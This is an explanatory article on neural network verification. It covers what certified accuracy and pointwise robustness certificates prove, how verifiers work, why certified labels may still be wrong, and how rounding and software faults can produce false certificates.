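# What certified accuracy and pointwise robustness certificates allow an assessor to claim

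## Local robustness, certificates and the steps from proof to claim

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole range of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers apply it mostly to classifiers, and they most often try to prove local robustness, which means that changing a given input by less than a stated amount never changes the classifier's answer. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, works on one input at a time. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers run the verifier on a set of test inputs and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of those inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

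An assessor is a person or body that judges evidence about a model and states what that evidence supports. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out how to use formal proofs of this kind in such a judgement. People who ask for an assessment usually want to know how a system will behave in use, and a percentage of test inputs does not answer that directly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) observed in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that researchers often do not specify what a collection of local proofs guarantees about the model's overall behaviour.

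### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For a network that sorts photographs, the input is a list of the pixels' colour values. The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this research, has ten labels, such as airplane and frog, and a test set of 10,000 images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the image size as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each input has 3,072 numbers.

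*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen change, too small to see, could make an image classifier change its prediction. It called the altered images adversarial examples. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) on networks with built-in guarantees, Biggio and coauthors had independently found the same weakness in other classifiers. The tutorial adds that adversarial changes take little computation to find, but small ones rarely occur by chance. A classifier can therefore score very well on ordinary test images and still have an adversarial example close to most of them.

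### What counts as a small change

A proof needs an exact definition of a "small" change, which a distance provides. The two main distances are L∞ and L2. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. It doesn't limit how many values change, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The radius, ε, is the largest distance the property has to cover. If an input had only two numbers, the region within the radius would be a square for L∞ and a disc for L2.

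Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move up or down by as much as eight steps, independently of the others. A value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Even counting only whole steps, an image with no values near 0 or 255 has 17 to the power of 3,072 versions inside this region. That number has about 3,780 digits, so the versions cannot be tested one by one. Even a change of a single step per value can alter an image classifier's answer, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed with GoogLeNet.

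An L2 radius limits the combined change across all values. With a radius of 0.5, one value could move by half its full range if no others changed. If all 3,072 values changed equally, each could move by a little over two steps of 1/255 of its range. An assessor therefore needs to know which distance a radius refers to before interpreting it.

The radius also does not measure what a person would notice. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) scored attacks of size 8/255 with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The average was 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. A minority of the changes were visible on close inspection. As the radius grows, the changes soon stop being subtle. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated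 pictures, average LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.40 at 32/255.

### Local robustness at a point

Write F(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. The usual definition, which Leino (2023) also adopts in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, then runs as follows:

F is locally robust at x with radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ at distance at most ε from x.

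The definition compares the classifier's label for x′ with its label for x, not with the true label, so a wrong answer can be locally robust. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), uses a stricter version in which every x′ must receive the true label. The two versions agree wherever the classifier labels x correctly.

A certificate is a proof that local robustness holds at one input for a stated radius. The word also covers statements with a known, small chance of error, such as those from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

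### How a verifier works

Suppose that the classifier gives x the label y. The label can change within the region only if another label's score reaches the score for y. A verifier therefore tries to prove that the margin, which is the score for y minus the score for another label, stays above zero throughout the region for every other label. For common networks, finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

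Verifiers start with an easier task, which is to find a number that the margin never falls below. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It takes the lowest and highest values of each input number within the region, uses them to calculate the lowest and highest values of each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the scores. The final ranges contain every score that the region can produce, but they usually also contain scores that it cannot produce.

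A small network shows why. The input is a single number, x = 0, and the radius is 1, so x′ runs from −1 to 1. The first layer has two units, a = max(0, x′) and b = max(0, −x′). Both use a ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin is 1.5 − a − b. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval method gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 on the margin, which does not prove robustness because it is below zero. But a and b can never both be 1, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. The true minimum margin is 0.5, so the classifier is locally robust. The interval method missed this because it treated the two units as independent.

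Splitting the problem into two cases removes the loss. For x′ between 0 and 1, b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. For x′ between −1 and 0, a is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. If the margin had been 0.8 − a − b, splitting would have given a lower bound of −0.2, and the input x′ = 1 would have been a counterexample because it reaches that bound.

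This procedure is called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a verifier can split the region of inputs, or it can fix a ReLU unit as on or off and treat each setting as its own case. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) prefers splitting on the units because this works better for inputs with many dimensions. The verifier sets aside every case whose bound is above zero, splits the others again and looks for counterexamples along the way. Each further split can double the number of cases, so running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. The strongest current tools still use the method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place in that year's round of the field's annual contest. α,β-CROWN combines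 branch and bound with linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the input and so lose less precision than plain intervals do.

A designer can build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant, as the input moves. The margin at x then gives a radius within which the label cannot change, without any search. For the L2 distance, Brau and colleagues give this radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by the product of L and the square root of 2. With a gap of 0.7 and L = 1, the radius is just under 0.5. The calculation takes one run of the network, though the true distance to the nearest change of label may be larger than the certified radius.

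### Soundness, completeness and three possible results

For one input and one radius, a verifier returns one of three results. "Verified" means it found a proof. "Refuted" means it found a counterexample, an input within the radius that receives a different label. "Inconclusive" means it found neither, because it ran out of time or memory, or its bounds were too loose to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for an input where local robustness fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of the two definite results. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. Without soundness, a "verified" result would not establish local robustness, and Leino requires soundness of any valid certification procedure but treats completeness as optional. Interval bounds alone are sound but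 incomplete, as the small network example showed. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete in principle.

Verifiers usually run under a time limit, and De Palma and colleagues note that such limits make even complete verifiers incomplete in effect. The competition, for example, caps the total time for each set of problems at six hours, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. Published definitions can hide this incompleteness. Mangal and colleagues describe a certifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, so a 0 from an incomplete certifier may mean that it found a counterexample or that it reached no answer.

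### Proofs and failed attacks

An attack is a program that searches the region around an input for a counterexample. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the radius. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust within that radius, because anyone can run the network on the input it found and see the different label. When tools disagree, the competition's organisers therefore require the tool that reports a violation to supply a working counterexample.

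A failed attack establishes very little about local robustness. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 26 networks in which they planted 206 counterexamples. They trained each network to give wrong answers at the planted inputs while resisting attacks, then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could still find. Those attacks find no fault in the remaining cases, although local robustness fails in all of them. The benchmark shows that a good attack can miss a counterexample, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to make it happen.

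Li and colleagues explain that attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and verifiers give a lower bound. For example, on 1,000 test images at a radius of 2/255, a sound verifier might prove 620 correctly labelled images robust, while 700 keep their correct label under every attack tried. The number of images that are both correctly labelled and robust is then somewhere from 620 to 700. A better attack could lower the upper bound, but not below 620, because those images are proven robust.

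### Five claims of rising strength

An assessor with those 620 proofs might make any of five claims. Each goes further than the one before it and needs a different kind of support.

1. The classifier gives the same label to every input within 2/255 of this image. This is a matter of proof. It concerns one image, one distance and one radius.

2. Of this test set, 62% is correctly labelled and verified. This takes counting. Each image in the count needs its own proof, and also a recorded true label to compare with the classifier's answer.

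3. At least a certain share of new images from the same distribution would be correctly labelled and verified. The test distribution is the process that produced the test images, and a different 1,000 images from it would have given a somewhat different count. The step therefore needs statistics. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far the share in a random sample is likely to stray from the share in the whole distribution. The assessor has to state a figure below 62% and attach a small chance of being wrong.

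4. The same holds of the images that the system meets in deployment. This rests on an assumption, namely that those images arise in the same way as the test images did. Neither the verifier nor the statistical formula can check it. Support has to come from knowledge of where the system operates and what reaches it.

5. A user can rely on this particular decision. A percentage for a whole population leaves open whether this input belongs to the favourable part. Running a certifier on the input itself, and withholding the answer when it fails, brings back a proof that the label is stable. Whether the label is correct remains an assumption, because in use nobody has the true label to compare it with, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

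## What a single certificate proves

A certificate at x with radius ε guarantees that every input within ε of x receives the same label. Any input at a smaller distance d from x therefore has a certificate with radius ε − d, because every point within ε − d of that input is within ε of x. If two inputs have certificates with radius ε but receive different labels, they must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels.

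A certificate covers only perturbations within its radius, so an image certified at 8/255 may have a counterexample at 9/255. Within that radius, it guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same, and the scores can still change a great deal. It also applies only to the input the verifier received, which in use might already be an altered copy of some other image.

### Stable labels and correct labels

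A classifier that answers "cat" for every input is locally robust at every input and radius, which is trivial to prove because its output never changes. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show cats, so its certified accuracy on them is 10% at any radius. All 10,000 of its certificates are valid, but 9,000 of them are for wrong answers. Brau and colleagues make the same point about realistic models, noting that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong within the certified radius of x.

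Correctness needs a second function, F\*, which gives each input its true label. For photographs this is in practice the label that people would agree on. An assessor can conclude that the classifier F is correct throughout the region from the certificate and two premises:

- The centre is right: F(x) = F\*(x).
- The true label is constant: F\*(x′) = F\*(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

Then F(x′) = F(x) = F\*(x) = F\*(x′). The certificate supplies only the first of these three equalities.

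The first premise rests on the recorded labels, which contain some errors. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found an image that appeared twice in a set of photographed house numbers, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. In a set of animal photographs, they found three images that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Some images may have no certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

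The second premise is harder to check, because the region consists almost entirely of images that nobody has looked at. Some definitions include it. For example, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. The definition of local robustness has no such condition. Mangal and colleagues state the premise as an assumption of their theorem linking certified accuracy to accuracy under attack.

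The second premise fails if some x′ within the radius truly belongs to a different class from x. The certificate proves that both receive the same label, so the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. A larger certified radius is more likely to include such an x′.

### Images that change class inside the certified region

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for altered images that people would label differently from the originals although the classifier's answer stays the same. They called this reverse of an ordinary adversarial example an invariance-based adversarial example.

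They used MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. Their program took a test image and found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test image towards that one as far as the permitted radius allowed. This produced 100 images at an L∞ radius of 0.3 and 100 at 0.4, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

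Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. At radius 0.3, 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At radius 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All of the raters gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so carelessness alone does not explain these results.

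The team then tested a network that other researchers had certified at 87% accuracy for radius 0.4. On the 100 automatic images, the network gave the original test label 96 times, about what one would expect from its certificates, but it agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but they object that the figure does not mean the network gets 87% of attacked digits right.

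A radius of 0.4 is very large because it allows black background to brighten to 0.4 and a white stroke to darken to 0.6, which can leave little contrast. At 0.5, every image could turn into the same uniform grey, so no two images with different labels could both have certificates. The problem may therefore vanish at modest radii, although the experiments give some reason for doubt. The team trained a series of networks to resist attacks of increasing size, and the more robust networks agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse on them than an ordinary network. However, the altered images in that test still had changes of 0.3 or 0.4, so the result is evidence about how such training affects a network, not about whether true labels change within 0.1.

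Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault, because the dataset contains only centred, cleaned-up digits. A network can score well on the test set by relying on features such as the number of bright pixels, which has little to do with what makes an 8 an 8. Within MNIST, that number still predicts the label 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4.

A better distance would solve the problem in principle, if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. L∞ and L2 fall far short of this standard. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

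### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They measured the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels in each of four standard datasets. The table compares these distances with the radii that researchers commonly use. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

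| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual radius, so the regions around differently labelled images do not overlap. They prove that, for classes separated in this way, some classifier is both correct and robust at every image. To show that real networks can come close, they trained one with the CIFAR-10 test images included, and it kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at radius 0.031. Because its training included the test labels, the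 result shows only that such a network exists.

Zhang and Sun reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat labels as uncertain, estimate how much the classes overlap, and derive an upper bound on certified accuracy that falls as the radius grows. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured a finite set of images with one recorded label each, while Zhang and Sun estimate the distribution from which such a set is drawn.

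Separation is weaker than the constant-label premise because it concerns only the distances between collected images, while the premise concerns every possible image in the region. In MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so regions of radius 0.3 around them do not touch. Yet at that radius, Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in 21% of the automatically generated images. Mangal and colleagues cite measurements by Yang and colleagues to support their separation assumption, but for the constant label they argue only that separation makes it feasible.

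### The premise at everyday radii

The most direct evidence at a common radius comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, misclassifying 2,629 attacked test images. Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence.

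By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the altered picture clearly showed another class. The rest showed no clear object. If those judgements are right, any classifier that correctly labels the original of one of these 280 images, and has a certificate there at 8/255, must mislabel the altered version.

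The panel was small, with only three colleagues and a language model, and CIFAR-10 images are so coarse that people sometimes misread them even before an attack. The count could also be too low, because the attacks were designed to fool the network and changed what people saw only as a side effect. Bartoldson and colleagues did not show anyone the 7,371 images on which the attacks failed. A search for changes that alter what people see might find more label changes, including among those images.

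Work on human vision suggests that the search method matters a great deal. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. Changes of the same size designed with a network trained to resist attacks moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

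The L2 limit in that experiment was 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, a change of that size moves each value by about 20/255. Researchers commonly train robust networks of this kind for an L2 radius of 3, a tenth as large, so the result does not undermine certificates at such radii. It does show that people seemed stable under earlier attacks partly because of how researchers had searched for those attacks.

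*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people recognised images altered by 8/255 as altered more than 80% of the time. This does not settle whether the correct label changed, because a visibly speckled horse is still a horse. To test the premise that the label stays correct, an assessor has to ask people what the image shows, ideally using images chosen to change their answer.

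Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the dataset and the radius. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, it fails so often that the certified figure no longer means what it usually does. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it seems to hold for most images, though clear exceptions have been found for a few per cent so far.

### How much the certified regions cover

Even where both premises hold, a certificate covers only its own region. For CIFAR-10 the size of that region is easy to calculate. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can lie anywhere in an interval of length 16/255, about 6% of its full range. The region therefore fills at most

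(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694

of the space of possible images. It fills somewhat less if some values are near 0 or 1, where the edge of the range cuts the interval short. Certificates for all 10,000 test images together cover at most about 10^−3690. An L2 region of radius 0.5 is smaller still, at about 10^−4390 of the space.

These numbers are very weak evidence of how a classifier will perform, because volume counts all possible images equally and almost all of them look like television static. The regions around every photograph anyone will ever take would also fill a negligible share of the space, and a classifier could have certificates for nearly the whole volume without having one for any photograph.

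The important quantity is the probability that the next real input falls inside a certified region. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) proposed a measure of this kind in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They criticise the usual practice of asserting robustness only for a finite set of images. They instead measure how likely an image is to be robustly classified when it comes from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling real ones. The result depends on how closely the generated images match real ones. Five people who looked at 100 digits from the paper's generator could identify 96 correctly.

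The distances between real images show how often a new image lands inside an existing region. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that on MNIST, the regions around the training images cover 0% of the test images. For every digit, even the two most similar images are much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

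For CIFAR-10, the evidence comes from a side experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their main measurements excluded pairs of images from the same class, which are the most likely to be close together. In the side experiment, they gave each image one of the ten labels at random and measured again, so about nine in ten pairs had different labels regardless of what the images showed. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different random label was 0.098, or 25/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

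Distance is the same in both directions, so the 50,000 training images can stand in for new inputs. Setting aside the pairs that the random labels hid, no training image falls inside the region around any test image. If the training images behave like independent new draws, the true rate at which new inputs fall inside any of these regions is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

Near-duplicates are the exception. The same experiment found a smallest distance of zero in Restricted ImageNet because some images appear more than once. A fixed camera filming a still scene would also produce many near-identical inputs, and a certificate for one frame might well cover the next.

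Larger radii would not solve the problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different random label was 0.475. With the real labels, the average distance to the nearest image of another class was 0.479. A region wide enough to reach a typical new image would therefore be about as likely to reach an image of a different class, and the true label could no longer be constant inside it. In practice, counterexamples limit the radius further. Geng and colleagues show a handwritten 1 with a counterexample at a distance of 0.2, much closer than the test image the region would have to reach.

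Geng and colleagues use a differently shaped region, made up of all inputs that switch units of the network on and off in a given pattern. Images of the same digit tend to share such patterns. For the digit 1, they found a pattern shared by 84% of the test images, and a verifier proved that the network labels every input with that pattern as a 1. This region covers far more real images than any set of small regions. But the proof again shows only that the network's label is stable. The premise that every input in the region has the same true label is also harder to defend, because nobody has shown that all images with the pattern look like a 1.

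For image classifiers, certificates at test points are evidence about new images only in the way that a sample is evidence about a population.

### Networks with few inputs

A proof can cover every possible input when the network has only a few inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers have reproduced as a set of small networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "weak left" (a gentle left turn).

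Suppose each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the boxes are 16/255 wide, as before. Sixteen boxes span one input, so 16^5, or 1,048,576, cover the whole domain of five inputs. At one second per box, a single computer would check them all in about twelve days. With ten inputs it would take about 35,000 years, and with 3,072 it would be infeasible.

Even if a network has few input variables, certificates around test points may not cover its input domain. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows this with three reference points in the part of the ACAS Xu domain where the right advice is "weak left". The boxes that a verifier can prove around those points fill only a small portion of that part, so most unseen inputs there lie outside them. Full coverage comes from laying boxes edge to edge, regardless of where the test points are.

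The verifier cannot certify some of these boxes, because the advice has to change somewhere. It can split the boxes that straddle a change into smaller ones until only a thin layer along the boundary is undecided. Proving that the advice is correct also requires a statement of what the right advice is. The "weak left" region has an irregular shape, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* considers it impractical to describe by hand. But engineers can write simpler requirements for a whole range of inputs, for example that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can then prove the requirement for every input in that range, without using any test points.

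## How a verdict of "verified" can be wrong

Even if a verification method has been correctly proved sound, a program that implements it can wrongly return a verdict of "verified". For the verifiers described so far, such errors come from rounding and software faults, and their probability is unknown. Randomized smoothing adds a sampling error, whose probability has a known upper limit.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

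Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, calculated with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the usual 32-bit format). As Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, each operation adds a small rounding error, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store the last digit of 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1.

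A single layer of a network can add up thousands of products, and different software libraries and processors add them in different orders. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not fix the order. The same file can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines.

Rounding can also break a property that holds exactly for real numbers. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

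Whether rounding errors invalidate a certificate depends on the size of the margin the verifier proved. If rounding changes each score by at most η anywhere in the region, it changes the margin between two scores by at most 2η. A correctly proved lower bound above 2η on the margin in exact arithmetic therefore means that the label is also stable in the network as it actually runs. If η is one millionth, a bound of 0.5 is more than enough, but a bound of 0.000001 leaves the question open. Because η has to hold for every input in the region, measuring rounding error on some inputs gives only an estimate of it.

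Quantisation makes η much larger. It stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, in shorter formats to save memory and time. BFloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and 8-bit formats keep about one. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) cites earlier findings that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones. A quantised copy is in effect a different network, so it needs its own certificates.

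### False certificates at the edge of the radius

Verifiers also calculate in floating point, so they can round a bound in the wrong direction. Jin and colleagues looked for certificates that rounding had made false. They began with linear classifiers, for which a short formula gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label. They generated 10,000 random classifiers for each number of inputs. Once the classifiers had enough inputs, about half had a counterexample inside the computed radius. The violations were often tiny. For one MNIST digit, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the counterexample was at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

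Those distances were themselves rounded. When the team required a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance, the rate for random classifiers fell to about 5%. For 45 linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

For neural networks, the team first found an altered image with a different label, then tested whether a verifier would certify the original image at exactly that distance. A sound verifier would never do so. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden unit. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%) on an ordinary network with 100 hidden units. Here the team used only rounded distances.

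The team set each radius to the distance of a known counterexample, so these percentages are not error rates for normal use. An assessor normally fixes one radius for all images in advance, and few images are likely to have their nearest counterexample at almost exactly that distance. The results show that a "verified" verdict can be wrong when a counterexample lies right at the edge of the region.

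Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety allowance from each certified radius is not always enough to cover rounding error. In an extreme case they constructed, with input values in the billions, the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the true value always lies between them. When they reported the lower limit of the radius, they no longer found any false certificates for the random linear classifiers. They left applying the method to neural network verifiers for future work. Even then, it would account only for rounding in the verifier's calculations, not in the deployed network.

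### Verdicts that depend on the hardware

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples in the field's annual competition violated the required property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once requiring a counterexample to work exactly on the evaluation computer and once allowing it to miss by up to one millionth.

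In the published tables for the main track, the seven tools together had 7,554 "verified" results that stood under the exact rule, but 433 of them count as wrong under the looser rule. SobolBox accounts for 382 of these. The other six tools account for 51, or 0.8% of their 6,432 results, and none of the 1,493 results from α,β-CROWN changed. These shares may not apply to an ordinary test set, because the competition includes many properties besides the robustness of image classifiers and its proposers often choose hard cases.

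Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The organisers ran every counterexample with fixed versions of the same software and gave no tolerance on the input. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's "verified". The organisers accept that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle which result is correct in borderline cases, because their reference calculation is rounded too.

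Some developers do account for rounding. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in both years, says its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic.

### Verifying the code that will run

In principle, engineers could avoid the gap between the mathematical network and the running one by verifying the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested how well existing tools do this. They ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks. They knew that 450 of the pieces met their requirement and 462 did not. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the pieces, wrong on 3%, and gave no definite answer on the rest, so about one in five definite answers was wrong.

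A wrong answer here can be either a false proof or a false alarm. The tools were also not built for neural networks, so the 3% figure is not an error rate for α,β-CROWN or its competitors.

To build part of the benchmark, the team translated networks from the verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 problems (about 1%), none of the counterexamples still worked, so changing the implementation removed the evidence for the "refuted" verdict. The team could not run the same check on the "verified" results, which have no counterexample to rerun, and had to accept them unchecked.

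### Faults in a published certifier

Rounding errors are usually small, but a programming error can make almost every certificate false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. The certifier calculates each radius from an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the scores can change, so an estimate that is too low makes every radius too large.

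The team found that the program could underestimate the rate for networks with very small weights because of a programming error and rounding. Another error made it certify any input whose scores were all equal, although the label is least stable at such points. The underlying method also approaches the true rate from below, so its result is never guaranteed to be high enough.

To show how much damage this could do, the team rescaled the weights of an MNIST network. The certifier then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. But of the 10,000 test images, the team found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

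They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker confirms that every output the program certifies is robust according to a precise definition. The program calculates with exact fractions, and its estimate of the rate of change approaches the true value from above. On three networks trained with Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's method for making networks robust, the replacement gave certified accuracies only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points below those of the original certifier. The faults had therefore hardly affected the results on these networks, but they matter more to an assessor who receives a network from someone with an interest in the outcome.

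The replacement works only for fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Calculating the rate of change took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary accuracy of only 57.7%. The proof also describes the network in real-number arithmetic, a gap that Tobler and colleagues name as a topic for future research.

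### Tests with known answers

Competition organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so they can mark a "verified" result as wrong only if some tool finds a counterexample. Their count of wrong results also includes refutations without a valid counterexample. In 2026, Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 wrong results, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one and solved 3,164 problems.

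A low count of wrong "verified" verdicts is weak evidence that a verifier is sound if counterexamples to the test problems are hard to find. Some benchmarks leave out most of the images on which attacks succeed. The team that proposed one such benchmark, built on vision transformers, warns that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

Benchmarks with known answers are better for catching wrong verdicts. In SoundnessBench, a "verified" result on any case with a planted counterexample points to a fault. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into small networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the right answer is known for all 100 networks. Passing does not prove a verifier sound, because these artificial networks may not trigger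 a fault that appears on an image classifier. A clear failure is good reason to reject the verifier's verdicts until its developers have found the cause.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a "refuted" verdict by running the counterexample, but a "verified" verdict usually comes without such evidence. A verifier could provide evidence by recording its proof. For the small network in the first section, the record would list the two cases, x′ from −1 to 0 and x′ from 0 to 1, with the lower bound of 0.5 for each. A separate program would check that the cases cover the whole region and that each bound is correct. These checks are much easier than finding the right way to split the region, so the checker can be short.

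A short program is easier to prove correct than a long one, so Tobler and colleagues verified a small certifier instead of a full search procedure. A checker must still handle rounding properly, and its result applies only to the network as the proof describes it.

Both competition reports list proofs for "verified" results as a longer-term goal, so the organisers do not yet require them. Until such proofs are common, an assessor can get some independent evidence by running a second verifier that does not share the first one's code.

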